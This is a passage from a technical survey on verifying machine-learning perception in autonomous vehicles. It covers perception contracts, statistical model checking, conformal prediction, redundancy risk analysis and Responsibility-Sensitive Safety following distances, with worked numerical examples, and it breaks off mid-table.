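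A solver can prove correctness, because correctness depends only on the controller's code and a model of how the vehicle moves. Conformance depends on camera images, and *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) says it can't be proved because no formal specification states which images belong to which true state. Engineers therefore test it on images with known ground truth. The more error a contract accepts, the easier it is to conform to and the harder it is to prove correct. A contract that accepts every estimate proves nothing, and no real module conforms to one that accepts only perfect estimates.

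### A lane-keeping example

Suppose a car's offset from the lane center, *d*, must stay between −1 and 1. The module reports y = d + e, where *e* is its error. The controller corrects half of the reported offset, so the next offset is

d − 0.5y = d − 0.5(d + e) = 0.5(d − e)

This is between −1 and 1 exactly when |d − e| ≤ 2. Since |d − e| is at most |d| + |e|, the car is safe if

|e| ≤ 2 − |d|

The tolerable error is therefore 2 at the center of the lane, 1.2 at an offset of 0.8, and 1 at the edge. If the error at an offset of 0.8 is −1.2, the module reports −0.4, so the controller steers the wrong way and the car ends up exactly at the edge. An error of −1.5 would take the car to 1.15, outside the lane.

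The limit is stricter than necessary because it is the same for overestimates and underestimates. At d = 1, the exact condition allows any error from −1 to 3. Overestimating the offset makes the car steer harder toward the center, which is harmless unless the car overshoots the opposite edge.

The result also depends on which safety property engineers choose to prove. They often prove that a controller is safe by showing that the car never moves farther from the center. In the example, this requires 0.5|d − e| ≤ |d|, which holds if |e| ≤ |d|. The table compares this rule with the original one and with a relaxed version that lets the car move anywhere within 0.5 of the center.

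| Offset | Error allowed if the car must stay in the lane | Error allowed if it must never move outward | Error allowed if it may drift within 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the strict rule, a perfectly centered car can tolerate no error, although it is in the safest place in the lane. In a simulated electric car using the lane-detection network LaneNet, Hsieh and colleagues found that their contracts failed around the center of the lane for this reason. Those failures disappeared when they required only that a combined measure of offset and heading stay below a fixed limit. The contracts still failed where the car was near the edge and pointing outward, which is actually dangerous.

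### Building contracts from data

Researchers have tried several ways of finding a suitable M(x). Hsieh and colleagues divide the possible states into a grid and use linear regression to find LaneNet's typical estimate in each cell, including any bias. A solver computes the distance from that estimate to the nearest one that would make the controller break the safety rule, and M(x) contains every estimate closer than this. On the finest grid, more than 90% of LaneNet's estimates fell within M(x) in several cells. They warn against reading such a rate as the probability that the car is safe, because the test images may not occur in the same proportions on the road.

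Astorga and colleagues generate contracts with a loop between two programs. One proposes a formula that accepts all the safe estimates in the data. The other searches for an estimate that the formula accepts but that would break the safety rule, and returns it as a counterexample. The loop ends when the search finds none. One of the resulting contracts applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the center and pointing slightly toward it. If the errors in offset (in meters) and heading (in radians) total less than 0.163, the heading error must be below 0.132 radians, about 7.6 degrees. A more complicated condition covers larger sums. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such formulas by hand.

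With the relaxed rule and a range of speeds, the program found contracts for all 40 regions of the state space. In 10 of those regions, however, some of LaneNet's training estimates were unsafe. The contracts there cover only the safe estimates, so they are requirements that LaneNet is already known to violate.

A single bound on perception error must be wide enough for the worst state, which can make a proof impossible. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) let the bound vary with the state and obtained tighter safety guarantees for a simulated car climbing a hill. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds an algorithm that chooses how to divide the states.

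### Landing an aircraft and racing a drone

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) also search for the environments in which a contract holds. Their main case is a simulated aircraft that approaches a runway from 2.3 km away. A neural network finds marked points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. To be safe, the aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink toward the touchdown point.

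Their algorithm first learns a contract from sampled images, making each set M(x) large enough to contain a chosen share of the estimates. It then computes every position the aircraft could reach if its estimates stayed within the contract. If all of these lie inside the boxes, the proof is complete. If some lie outside, the algorithm splits the starting positions into smaller groups, removes the environments with the largest perception errors, and learns a new contract. If all the positions at some moment lie outside, it reports a counterexample.

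The environments varied in ambient brightness, from 0.2 to 1.2, and in sun angle. After 12 refinements, the algorithm had removed much of the range below 0.6 and above 1.15. It had also removed a region of nearly normal brightness where glare from the sun hid the runway markings. At the same sun angle but in dimmer ambient light, the module worked well. An engineer who set separate limits on brightness and sun angle would have missed this interaction.

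The same study applied the method to a drone flying through gates in fog and dim light. The simulator reproduced the team's laboratory from photographs.

| | Landing | Drone racing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refinements | 12 | 23 |
| Conformance on the sampled images | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance during simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe flights in the environments kept | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
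| Unsafe flights in other environments | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The last row shows that the algorithm removed mostly environments that are dangerous. The evidence that the remaining environments are safe is weaker than an unconditional proof, because it assumes that every estimate conforms. In the landing flights, about 400 of roughly 30,000 estimates did not conform, or about 14 per flight. All thirty flights were still safe, since a nonconforming estimate removes the guarantee but does not necessarily cause a failure. However, that result is also consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%.

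*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from staying within limits to stability, which here means that the aircraft's deviation from its planned path shrinks to less than 3.6 m. The paper also uses Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying brightness and snow.

### Inverse contracts

A contract starts from the true state, which a vehicle on the road does not know. An inverse contract starts from the estimate and gives every true state that could have produced it:

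M⁻¹(y) = { x : y is in M(x) }

Suppose a contract allows the reported gap to the car ahead to be wrong by up to 20% of the true gap. A report of 24 m could come from a true gap as small as 20 m, overestimated by 20%, or as large as 30 m, underestimated by 20%. The inverse contract therefore gives a range of 20 to 30 m for the true gap, and a cautious controller brakes as if the gap were 20 m.

Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, tested a learned perception contract on a real quadcopter landing on a pad. The perception module located a printed marker on the pad, and its estimates were wrong mainly because the camera images lagged behind the drone's other measurements. A neural network trained on 5,000 measurements predicted a region that should contain the pad. If the region was too large to guarantee a landing within the 10 cm wide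 target box, the drone moved closer and measured again. It landed safely in all 10 runs, but succeeded in only one of 10 when it treated each estimate as exact.

### Correcting a cruise control system

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* applies inverse contracts to a car that follows another vehicle and stays in its lane. In the CARLA simulator, LaneNet found the lane and a YOLO network found the car ahead. The 54 test scenarios combined three roads, six weather conditions and three steering controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but with the real networks only the nine in clear weather were safe. In the other 45, the car left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead.

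The correction program uses the networks' estimates to predict a set of possible true states, then passes the controller the riskiest one, meaning the one closest to a collision or a lane departure. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe (73%), and the nine that were already safe stayed safe. The 33 corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception, so the added safety did not come from driving very slowly.

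The study attributes the 12 remaining failures to non-conformance. Its logs show that in each of them the true state was at some point outside the predicted set, in which case the safety proof does not apply. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. But the failures were unevenly distributed among the controllers:

| Steering controller | Unsafe before correction | Made safe |
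| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Kinematic | 15 | 15 |

All three controllers used the same inverse contract on the same roads and in the same weather, so non-conformance can be only part of the explanation, unless some controllers steered the car into states where the predictions were worse. The study does not report how often the true state left the predicted set in the 33 successful scenarios. If it also left the set in those scenarios, the controller's ability to recover from a bad estimate mattered too.

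Choosing the riskiest state also works better for braking than for steering. The proof assumes that any command that is safe in the riskiest state is safe in all the less risky ones. Braking for the shortest possible gap is usually safe for longer gaps too. But if the car could be near either edge of its lane, steering away from one edge can take it over the other, so no single state is right to act on.

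### Missed objects, new conditions and other controllers

Contracts handle errors in continuous estimates, such as a gap or an offset, better than missed objects. In one of Astorga and colleagues' images, LaneNet detects only two lanes of a three-lane road. A contract can still cover this error because it produces a wrong offset, with the software placing the car in the left-hand lane when it is in the right-hand one. When fog hides the car ahead from the detector completely, there is no gap estimate whose error the contract could bound.

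M(x), the set of outputs the contract allows in state x, can include "nothing there", so an engineer can work out where a miss is harmless. For a car that needs 28 m to stop, reporting no pedestrian is acceptable when the pedestrian is 35 m ahead, but not at 28 m, where one more frame without braking would be too late. Testing such a contract still requires data with labeled pedestrians. Existing contracts also apply only to single frames, and Astorga and colleagues leave sequences of frames to future work.

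A contract also guarantees little under conditions that nobody sampled. The quadcopter's inverse contract missed the true position in 0.19% of measurements under the camera settings used in training, but in 11.05% after Sun and colleagues increased the camera's lag. Li and colleagues likewise say that their guarantees make sense only if the images in use come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. To address this problem, *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a separate step that checks the guarantees against data from the place of deployment. The next section covers such probabilistic methods. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, avoid sampling by describing mathematically how the image changes with the vehicle's state. They can then prove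 bounds on what the controller will do, but only for changes that their description covers.

Finally, a correctness proof holds for only one controller. If the controller in the lane-keeping example corrected the whole reported offset instead of half, the next offset would be −e, and the tolerable error would be 1 everywhere. A module that is sometimes wrong by 1.5 at the center of the lane would be safe with the old controller but unsafe with the new one. Sun and colleagues argue that an inverse contract describes only the perception module, so engineers can pair it with any controller designed to accept a set of possible states. The cruise control study reused one inverse contract with three controllers, but using it with Pure Pursuit corrected fewer than half of the unsafe scenarios, so each new pairing still needs its own safety check.

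## Probabilistic requirements and statistical model checking

Real perception modules do not stay within a worst-case error bound in every frame. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes how BMW assessed its first "eyes-off" driving system. One example requirement is to detect a pedestrian within 50 m, with a distance error of at most 1 m. According to the paper, no current perception system can meet this requirement with certainty, because enough testing will always turn up a violation. Engineers therefore replace "always detects" with "detects with probability at least *p*".

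Probabilistic temporal logics have an operator for this. The running requirement becomes

P≥0.999 [ G ( near → F≤0.5 ( detected U ¬near ) ) ]

where "near" means that a pedestrian is in the path within 40 m. The formula is true if at least 99.9% of runs satisfy the part in brackets. Its strictness depends on what counts as a run. If a run is one encounter with a pedestrian, a drive with 100 independent encounters goes entirely well only about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). If a run is the whole drive, 99.9% of drives have to go entirely well.

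### Per frame, per encounter or per hour

Detector scores are usually computed per frame. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and the vehicle is in danger if it misses her in ten consecutive frames. The 10% figure alone is almost useless for estimating how often that happens.

| Relation between misses | Probability of ten misses in a row |
| --- | --- |
| Frames are independent | 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion |
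| After a miss, the next frame is also a miss 90% of the time | 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 3.9% |
| All ten frames fail together | 10% |

At 25 frames per second, ten frames last 0.4 seconds. The light, the person's clothes and the background hardly change in that time, so treating the frames as independent is a poor assumption.

A rate per encounter avoids this problem because it counts a run of misses as one failure. A rate per hour is easier to compare with accident statistics, but it also depends on where the vehicle drives. If the module fails once in 10,000 encounters and the vehicle has five encounters an hour, a failure occurs every 2,000 hours on average. On a road with one encounter an hour, the average rises to 10,000 hours even though the module has not improved.

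### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

Engineers often have only per-frame results, in the form of a confusion matrix, which counts how often a detector reports each true class as each class. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, showed how to compute from it the probability that a vehicle satisfies a temporal formula. Badithela's thesis chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* applies the method to PointPillars, a lidar-based detector, on nuScenes data. The detector's counts for pedestrians give these shares:

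| Distance (m) | Pedestrians | Reported as a pedestrian | Reported as another object | Not reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 10 | 2,907 | 63.6% | 1.9% | 34.5% |
| 11 to 20 | 8,222 | 66.2% | 0.5% | 33.3% |
| 21 to 30 | 6,887 | 62.3% | 2.8% | 34.9% |
| 31 to 40 | 5,484 | 60.2% | 6.5% | 33.3% |
| All | 23,500 | 63.3% | 2.8% | 33.9% |

The method builds a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Here a state is the car's position and speed. At each step, the model draws a random report using the probabilities for the true class, the controller reacts to it, and the car moves. The probability of going from state *s* to state *s*′ is the total probability of the reports that make the controller move the car to *s*′. A program such as PRISM or Storm then computes the probability that the chain satisfies the formula.

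In a small example, a car has three steps left before a crosswalk and can stop in time only if it brakes in at least two of them. It brakes whenever the detector reports the pedestrian, which has probability 0.633. Let V(n, b) be the probability of stopping with *n* steps left and *b* brakings still needed. Then

V(n, b) = 0.633 × V(n−1, b−1) + 0.367 × V(n−1, b)

If the car must brake in at least one of the two remaining steps, it stops in time with probability 1 − 0.367² = 0.865. If it must brake in both, the probability is 0.633² = 0.401. The overall probability of stopping in time is therefore V(3, 2) = 0.633 × 0.865 + 0.367 × 0.401 = 0.695. With the same detector but a controller that kept braking after the first report, the car would fail to stop in time only if the detector missed the pedestrian in both of the first two steps, and the probability of stopping in time would rise to 0.865.

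The chain draws a new report at every step, so it assumes that misses in successive frames are independent. It also has no tracker to keep track of an object through a missed frame. Badithela leaves tracking to future work and gives its absence as one reason the computed probabilities are far below the 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁹ that people expect of such systems.

### Why errors differ in importance

In Badithela's example, the car must stop just before the crosswalk if a pedestrian is waiting there, and must not stop otherwise. Tuning the detector to report pedestrians more often raises recall, but the car then also stops for trash cans, which violates the requirement. The best balance between missed pedestrians and false detections depends on the controller and the formula, so maximizing recall is not always right.

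Counting every object separately can also be too strict. A car approaching five pedestrians will stop if the detector reports one of them. Badithela therefore also measures how often the detector reports any pedestrian in a zone that contains at least one. When the zones are rings 10 m wide around the car, PointPillars does so in 75% of cases. This measure is too lenient, because the reported pedestrian may be behind the car while the detector misses the one in front. Dividing each ring into patches about as wide as a car lowers the figure to 63%.

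The calculation also works in reverse, from a target for the vehicle to a requirement on the detector. In one example, the car must behave correctly toward a pedestrian at distance *d* with probability at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), for *d* from 1 to 10. The detector must then recognize pedestrians with probability at least 1.02 − 0.063d, and never less than 0.6. The minimum is 96% at a distance of 1 and 71% at a distance of 5. If a unit is one meter, PointPillars would violate the requirement at every distance below about 6 m. The example is only illustrative, since the vehicle's target falls to zero at a distance of 10.

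### Keeping an airplane on a taxiway

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the method to TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system. The network uses a camera image to estimate how far an airplane is from the center line of a taxiway and at what angle it is pointing. The researchers sorted the angles into three classes and computed a confusion matrix from 11,108 images.

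| True heading | Images | Reported as straight | Reported as left | Reported as right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

One of their two properties is P=? [ F (heading error) ], the probability that the airplane ever points more than 35 degrees away from the center line. Two steps of their published model show how a violation arises:

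1. The airplane starts on the center line, heading straight. If the network reports a left heading, the controller steers right. Allowing for errors in position too, the airplane ends up right of the line and heading right with probability 0.266.
2. From there, the controller steers right again with probability 0.037, mainly because the network reports the right heading as left. In the model, this second turn exceeds 35 degrees.

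The probability of a violation within two steps is therefore about 0.266 × 0.037, or 1%. The network reports a right heading as straight more than three times as often as left, but that error almost never causes a violation in the second step. The controller either steers left anyway, because the reported position is right of the line, or goes straight and lets the airplane drift. Three heading classes are a crude substitute for the network's continuous output, so the 1% is not a failure rate for the real system.

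Every entry in the matrix is an estimate. Of 1,972 right headings, 211 were reported as left, which gives a rate of 10.7% with a 95% confidence interval of about 9.3% to 12.1%. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to carry this uncertainty through the whole chain. FACT could not go beyond four steps within two hours, whereas PRISM computed single probabilities for 30 steps in under 0.1 seconds. When computing the intervals, they also left out every transition that never occurred in their data. No left heading was reported as right in 2,101 images, for example, but that is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.14%.

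They also added a check on the network's internal values that rejects suspicious images, after which the system takes a new one. The check accepted 82.1% of the images, and among these, 4.8% of right headings were reported as left, down from 10.7%. The system gives up after a set number of rejections in a row, ten in the published model. If rejections are independent, ten in a row has a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million, but glare that lasts for several seconds could cause all ten.

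Lighting also affects the matrix. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25% on bright images and 53.87% on dark ones. A matrix built from equal numbers of both would have an error rate of 27.4% and give a 0.6% probability of four errors in a row. But light usually stays the same during a run. If half of the runs are dark, the true probability is about 2.3%, four times as high, even if errors are independent once the light is fixed.

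Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate chain for each condition and join the chains in sequence. They can also bound the probability of failure without knowing the order of the conditions in advance. Proma and Vázquez (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, similarly list the possible situations in a grid and use tests to measure how often one leads to another. Separate chains still do not remove all dependence. According to *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), TaxiNet can mistake another runway marking for the center line, and this error can recur as long as the marking is in view.

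### Estimating the probability from runs

Statistical model checking simulates a system a finite number of times and uses statistics to decide whether the samples support the specification (Legay and Delahaye, 2010, *Statistical Model Checking*). A monitor evaluates the formula on each run, and the share of runs that satisfy it estimates the probability that a run satisfies it. The method needs no confusion matrix. Because each run contains whole sequences of frames, the estimate includes any dependence between frames that the simulator reproduces.

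*Statistical Model Checking Applied on Perception and Decision-making Systems for Autonomous Driving* (Quilbeuf, Barbier and colleagues, 2018) contains an early requirement of this kind for a perception system that reports the risk of a collision within one, two or three seconds. Throughout a run, the reported risk must be high whenever a collision is coming and low otherwise. The paper presents preliminary results for a decision-making system, but for perception it mainly discusses how hard it is to find suitable measures.

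The number of runs depends on the error ε and the confidence 1 − δ that engineers want. By the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound, also called the Okamoto bound, it is enough to have

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, this gives ln(40) / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs. Halving the error quadruples the number of runs. A larger network makes each run take longer but does not change the number of runs. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns et al., 2024) recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is based on the exact binomial distribution and needs at most 9,701 runs for the same guarantee.

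A study of statistical model checking tools found that many produce intervals that miss the true probability more often than their stated confidence level allows. Of eight tools that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, five used a sound method by default. An unsound method can give misleading results. For example, after 1,000 runs without a failure, a common textbook interval goes from 0 to 0, as if the test had proved that failures are impossible.

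An error of 0.01 is useless for rare failures, since it cannot distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 200. Engineers can instead ask how many runs without a failure would rule out the higher rate. If the true failure rate is *q*, the probability of *n* independent successes is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.0001, this falls below 5% at

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free encounters needed is three divided by the target rate. If one failure occurs, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

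### Stopping early and finding rare failures

A sequential test checks the results after every run and stops once they are clear enough to decide. The best-known method is the sequential probability ratio test, which *Toward Verifiable Real-Time Obstacle Motion Prediction for Dynamic Collision Avoidance* (2018) applied to predictions of how obstacles move. Suppose engineers want to know whether a module fails in at most 1% of encounters or in at least 3%, and accept a 5% risk of either mistake. The test tracks the ratio of how likely the results are under each rate, and stops when one rate makes them at least 19 times as likely as the other. Each success changes the ratio by a factor of 0.99/0.97 in favor of the 1% rate, and each failure changes it by a factor of 3 in favor of the 3% rate. The module passes if its first 145 encounters are all successes and fails if its first three are all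 failures. If the true rate is between 1% and 3%, the test may give either answer.

Stopping as soon as an ordinary confidence interval looks narrow enough is not valid, because the interval's width depends on the results so far and the test tends to stop when those results happen to be misleading. Budde and colleagues found that only two of ten tools used a sound method by default when the user specified the error instead of the number of runs.

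Rare-event methods make failures more frequent in simulation and then correct for the change. In importance sampling, engineers sample dangerous conditions more often and give those runs less weight. If fog occurs in 1% of real encounters but in half of the simulated ones, each foggy run has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Importance splitting, which *Verification of interlocking systems using statistical model checking* (2016) describes for railway signals, divides a rare event into a chain of less rare stages. For a missed pedestrian, the stages could be "undetected at 30 m", "undetected at 20 m" and "collision". The program restarts copies of the runs that reach one stage from that point. If each of the three stages is reached from the previous one with probability 1/100, a few thousand runs per stage can estimate a probability of one in a million. This works only if something random still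 happens after the restart. If the fog is already fixed and the network always gives the same output for the same image, all copies may end the same way.

### A driving study

In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of simulations by reusing them. They used Scenic and VerifAI to test a neural driving policy on four kinds of road: a straight segment, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve. They simulated each kind 1,000 times and combined the results to estimate probabilities for longer routes. Because a car leaving a straight road enters the intersection at a different speed and angle than in the separate simulations, they used importance sampling to reweight the simulation results.

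For comparison, every full route was also simulated 1,000 times. One requirement was that the car never stay below a slow-speed threshold for more than three steps in a row.

| Route | Probability from full runs | Probability from combined parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight, intersection | 0.675 | 0.707 |
| Straight, roundabout, curve | 0.431 | 0.474 |
| Curve, intersection, straight, intersection, curve | 0.382 | 0.382 |

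The Chernoff-Hoeffding bound puts an estimate from 1,000 full runs within 0.043 of the true value at 95% confidence. The combined estimates differed from the full-run estimates by more than 0.05 in eight of the 28 combinations of route and requirement, so the combined estimates are probably somewhat biased. The largest difference was 0.116, which Pomalapally and colleagues attribute to correlation between the end of one road segment and the start of the next.

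In 15 minutes, the new method produced on average 14.6 times as many runs as the other method. When both methods had the same computing time per route, their accuracy was about equal, so the advantage comes from reusing runs. The study didn't include a learned detector, so it tests the statistical method but not perception.

### Conformal prediction

Statistical model checking estimates how often a formula holds, while conformal prediction uses past errors to bound the error in the next case. For example, engineers might measure a module's largest distance error in each of 99 encounters, sort the errors, and take the 95th smallest, say 1.5 m. The largest error in a new encounter will then be at most 1.5 m with probability at least 95%.

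If the 99 past errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, the new error has a 5% chance of being among the five largest. The method needs no other assumption about the network or the distribution of its errors. In general, with *n* past errors and a tolerated miss rate α, engineers take the error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, they need at least 9,999 encounters.

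Such a bound can serve as *e* in the margin rule for signal temporal logic. If a monitor accepts a trace only when the trace's robustness degree exceeds 1.5 m, the probability that it accepts a trace that actually violates the formula is at most 5%.

Driving data is often not exchangeable. Ninety-nine consecutive frames of one drive resemble each other much more than they resemble a frame recorded a week later, so the order is not random. The example therefore uses one error per encounter. A change of season or camera also breaks exchangeability.

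Even when exchangeability holds, the 95% is an average over all encounters. If 10% of encounters happen at night, the bound could hold in 98% of daytime encounters but only 68% of nighttime ones. Engineers can calculate a separate bound for nighttime, but they need enough nighttime encounters to do so.

### Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

All these methods need too much data for very low failure rates, so engineers often calculate the failure rate of a redundant system from the rates of its parts. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) use this approach to argue for the safety of a vehicle in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*. Werling and colleagues give an example of a vehicle that brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. They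 estimate the miss rates as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002 and, assuming independence, calculate that the system fails in 1.1 of 100,000 encounters. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

The reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose heavy spray blinds two sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000. The failure rate is then ten times the rate calculated by assuming independence, but 1,000 test encounters have a 90% chance of including no such case.

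*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) takes this approach further for freight trains that travel at up to 120 km/h with no staff on board. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle, and the paper sets the tolerable rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Their design has three modules, each with two camera channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and the train brakes as soon as the three modules disagree. An obstacle therefore goes unnoticed only if all six channels miss it. They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that obstacles or degraded images occur twice a day.

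| | Probability of a miss | Misses per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module | 0.04² = 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three modules | 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The result is about 300 times better than required. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵ for a single module, but its formula gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The discrepancy does not affect the final figure.) Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that such a system could already be certified with cameras alone. The 4% is an illustrative assumption, and they did not test a working system. They judged from published reports that neither type of channel could yet achieve an error rate below 2%.

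The conclusion is very sensitive to shared failures. At two events a day, the tolerable rate allows about one miss in 830,000 events. If all six channels fail together more often than that, the system is too dangerous, however good the individual channels are. Showing directly that joint failures are rare enough would take about 2.5 million events without one, or more than 3,000 years of operation for a single train.

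Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test of independence between two perception channels. For each image, a program identifies the pixels essential to each channel's decision, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, engineers retrain or redesign the network. But two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss a dark obstacle in a tunnel. Finding no relation also doesn't rule out a shared failure as rare as one in 830,000.

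Fog, snow and sandstorms can cause all six channels to fail together, since all of them use cameras. The assessment assumes that at least one channel recognizes the degraded image and triggers an emergency stop. This recognition is also a perception task with its own miss rate. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest that adding radar and lidar would reduce the risk further, which would also make a shared failure less likely.

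### When the sample does not match the road

The figure of 30,000 encounters is valid only if each one is drawn independently from the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. Suppose a team records 100 encounters at each of 300 crosswalks. Encounters at the same crosswalk share its lighting, background and camera angle. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the standard correction for clustered samples divides 30,000 by 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, leaving the equivalent of about 2,750 independent encounters. That is enough to support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 900.

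The sample may also leave out the conditions that matter most. If the team records only by day, but 2% of real encounters happen at night and the module fails in 1% of those, nighttime failures alone amount to 2 in 10,000 encounters, twice the rate the test seemed to rule out. In simulation, the scenario program determines the mix of conditions, so an estimate can be precise for a mix that does not occur on real roads. For example, *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for sampling-based verification, needed only 381 samples to check with 99.9% confidence and an error of 0.1 whether TaxiNet brings an airplane back to within 1 m of the center line. The randomness in that test came from noise added to each pixel, so the guarantee does not cover darkness or wet pavement.

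Conditions can also change after the test. With a longer camera delay, the quadcopter's inverse contract failed far more often, which no number of extra samples from the old settings would have revealed.

Retraining changes the module, so the old count does not automatically apply to the new version. Engineers can replay the recorded encounters through the new network, which is much cheaper than driving again. But if they used failures in those recordings to improve the network, its success on the recordings no longer shows how it will do on new encounters, so they need fresh encounters for the estimate.

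## Formal traffic rules and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Traffic rules apply to every vehicle on the road, whatever software it runs, whereas a perception contract holds for one controller and a failure rate for one mix of conditions. The best-known attempt to write traffic rules as mathematics is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from five common-sense rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, remember that right of way is given, not taken, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

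No car can guarantee that it will never crash, because cars on all sides could close in and leave it nowhere to go. RSS therefore aims for a weaker guarantee, that a car never causes a crash as long as the others stay within stated assumptions. If every road user follows the rules, there are no collisions.

### The safe following distance

Suppose a rear car at speed v_r follows a front car at speed v_f. The rule against hitting someone from behind has to cover the worst case:

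1. The front car brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the rule assumes. It stops after v_f² / 2b_max.
2. The rear car needs a response time ρ before it brakes. In the worst case it accelerates at *a* until then, covering v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaching a speed of v_r + aρ.
3. It then brakes at b_min, the least braking the rule requires of it, and stops after another (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_min.

The rear car must not end up past the front car, so the gap has to be larger than

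d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max

or larger than 0 if this is negative. Comparing the stopping points is enough only if b_min is smaller than b_max, as Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, stresses. Once the two cars have the same speed, the front car then slows down faster, so the gap keeps shrinking until both stop. If the rear car braked harder than the front one, the gap could be smallest somewhere in between. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for movement along the lane with a machine-checked proof.

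For example, a rear car might travel at 20 m/s behind a front car travelling at 15 m/s. During a response time of 0.5 s, the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s², covering 10.4 m and reaching 21.5 m/s. It then brakes at the minimum rate of 4 m/s² and covers another 57.8 m before stopping. The front car brakes at the maximum rate of 8 m/s² and stops after 14.1 m. The safe distance is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 14.1 = 54.1 m.

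If the gap falls to this distance or less, the situation is dangerous, and the rear car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than 3 m/s² during the response time, and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. RSS has a similar rule for sideways distance, and two cars are in danger only when both distances are too short.

The safe distance depends on the parameter values as well as the formula. Hasuo cites a published set of values with a response time of 0.3 s and an acceleration of 2 m/s², which lowers the safe distance in this example to 45.1 m. If b_max were infinite, the rule would treat the front car as a stationary object and require 68.2 m. If the front car brakes harder than b_max, the proof no longer applies. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because they determine what one driver may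 expect of another.

IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions that a safety model has to make about other road users, such as how hard they may brake or accelerate and how fast they may go, but leaves the values open. These assumptions limit what the car in front may do, but not how badly a perception module may misjudge that car's speed.

### A wrong speed and a missing car

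Suppose the true gap is 50 m, and the module measures it correctly.

| What the module reports | Required gap | Verdict at 50 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
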